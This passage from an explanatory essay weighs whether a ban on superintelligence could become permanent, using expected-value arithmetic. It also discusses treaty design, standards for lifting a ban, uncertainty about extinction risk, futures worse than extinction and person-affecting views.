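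### How a temporary ban could become permanent

Bostrom worries that a pause could become a "permaban" without anyone deciding that it should. Each time the date for lifting it arrived, people might prefer to wait a little longer. Those in power might also always be healthy enough to gain from another few decades of safety work, even as one generation replaced another. He thinks rivalry would usually prevent endless postponement, but a well-enforced worldwide agreement would leave no rivals free to go ahead.

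A longtermist can estimate how much of this danger to accept. Suppose waiting a century would be worth 0.86 if people then built superintelligence, but there is a chance *c* that they never lift the ban. If a permanent ban is worth 0.1, waiting is better than building now at 0.8 only if

(1 − *c*) × 0.86 + *c* × 0.1 > 0.8,

which requires *c* to be below about 8%. With a permanent ban worth 0.54, the limit is about 19%. The limit is much higher when AI is more dangerous. If *p* is 50% now and would fall to 10%, even a longtermist who values the permanent ban at 0.1 can accept a 44% chance that the wait never ends.

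The wording of an agreement affects these odds. Yudkowsky and Soares's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* aims to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions" but has unlimited duration. A council could change its technical limits by majority vote, and the parties would review the treaty every three years. Changing its basic purpose would need the agreement of every state. If 190 states had joined and each independently had a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agreed would be

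0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 15%.

A state could withdraw after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. This rule is meant to keep withdrawal from being an easy way to build superintelligence, but it also makes the ban harder to end.

International law is a little more flexible. Finke points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time, even if it has no provision for ending, but only if all of them consent. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which include the Paris Agreement and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, specifies conditions that would end it completely. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period while a new organization works out when development could safely resume.

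The conditions for lifting a ban could also be too strict. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the *Statement on Superintelligence* because he could not see how research would proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". Zvi replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and that we should aim to reduce the risk to an acceptable level because never building it would have big downsides. One reader of the post asked whether any technology had ever met both of the statement's conditions.

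Whether a strict standard is worth the wait depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by about 1.4% a year, reaching 1% would take 216 years, and civilization would have an 81% chance of surviving that long. Waiting for 1% would be worth about 0.80, no better than building now. Reaching 0.1% would take 382 years, and the wait would be worth only 0.68. If the risk fell by 10% a year, people would reach 0.1% in about 50 years and could insist on that standard without losing much.

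The opposite mistake is to lift the ban too soon. Suppose that after a century the true risk is either 5% or 90%, and officials approve development either way, because they cannot tell which it is or because companies have pressed them to. A longtermist who values a permanent ban at 0.54 should prefer it to a ban these officials can lift if the chance that the true risk is 90% is above about 42%. For one who values a permanent ban at only 0.1, that chance would have to be above about 99%. Distrust of future officials can therefore justify a permanent ban, but mainly for people who already expect human settlers to do well.

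### Doubts about the comparison

Nobody knows *p*. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for a civilization-scale catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain. Some philosophers doubt the main arguments for expecting catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if those arguments fail, the broader case for longtermism may be weaker, because many longtermists regard AI as this century's largest existential risk. Someone who put *p* at 1% would have almost no reason to wait, even under the longtermist version of Bostrom's formula.

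Uncertainty can be a reason to delay if waiting would reduce it. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 5% or 95%. Building now is worth 0.5 on average. If 20 years of research revealed the true figure, people could build in the safe case and keep the ban in the dangerous one. With a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers and a permanent ban worth 0.54, this plan is worth about 0.73. If the ban is worth only 0.1, the plan is worth about 0.51, barely more than building now, because the ban would be a poor alternative if building proved dangerous.

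Uncertainty about *f* is harder to handle. If *f* is 0.9 on one theory of value and practically zero on another, someone who finds the two equally plausible might take the average, 0.45. Averaging this way treats the best future as equally important on both theories. Someone who measures value by adding up lives could reply that far more is at stake if their theory is right, so it should get more weight. There is no agreed way to compare the stakes across the two theories, and the choice of method can decide whether a permanent ban looks tolerable or disastrous.

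The comparison also gives every failure a value of zero, although some futures would be worse than extinction. Suppose that building superintelligence has a 20% chance of failure, including a 1% chance of a future filled with suffering that is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Building is then worth

0.8 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.2,

and even a ban worth 0.1 is better. Human settlers could spread suffering too, and Bostrom lists totalitarianism among the dangers of strictly enforcing a ban. A longtermist who fears terrible futures most should therefore compare how likely each choice is to cause them, and on what scale.

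If humanity died out on Earth under a ban, it would leave the galaxies to any aliens who came later, whereas a hostile superintelligence might take them for itself. This difference favors the ban if alien civilizations are common and would use the galaxies well.

Many people do not judge the future by adding up lives. For those who put people alive today first, Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off usually strengthens the case for building superintelligence sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that ordinary medical research, helped by narrow AI, could save many of these people without the danger of superintelligence, and that preserving the brains of those who die might let later doctors revive them. Bostrom agrees that much longer delays could make sense if treatments for aging arrived without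 superintelligence.

Others object to the gamble itself. In the first example, building now scores 0.8 despite a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% risk of extinction is wholly inconsistent with how societies treat dangers such as nuclear accidents. Someone who believes nobody may impose such a risk on billions of people without their consent will object however large the benefit. Strong public support, the second condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, would partly answer this objection, though people not yet born cannot consent.
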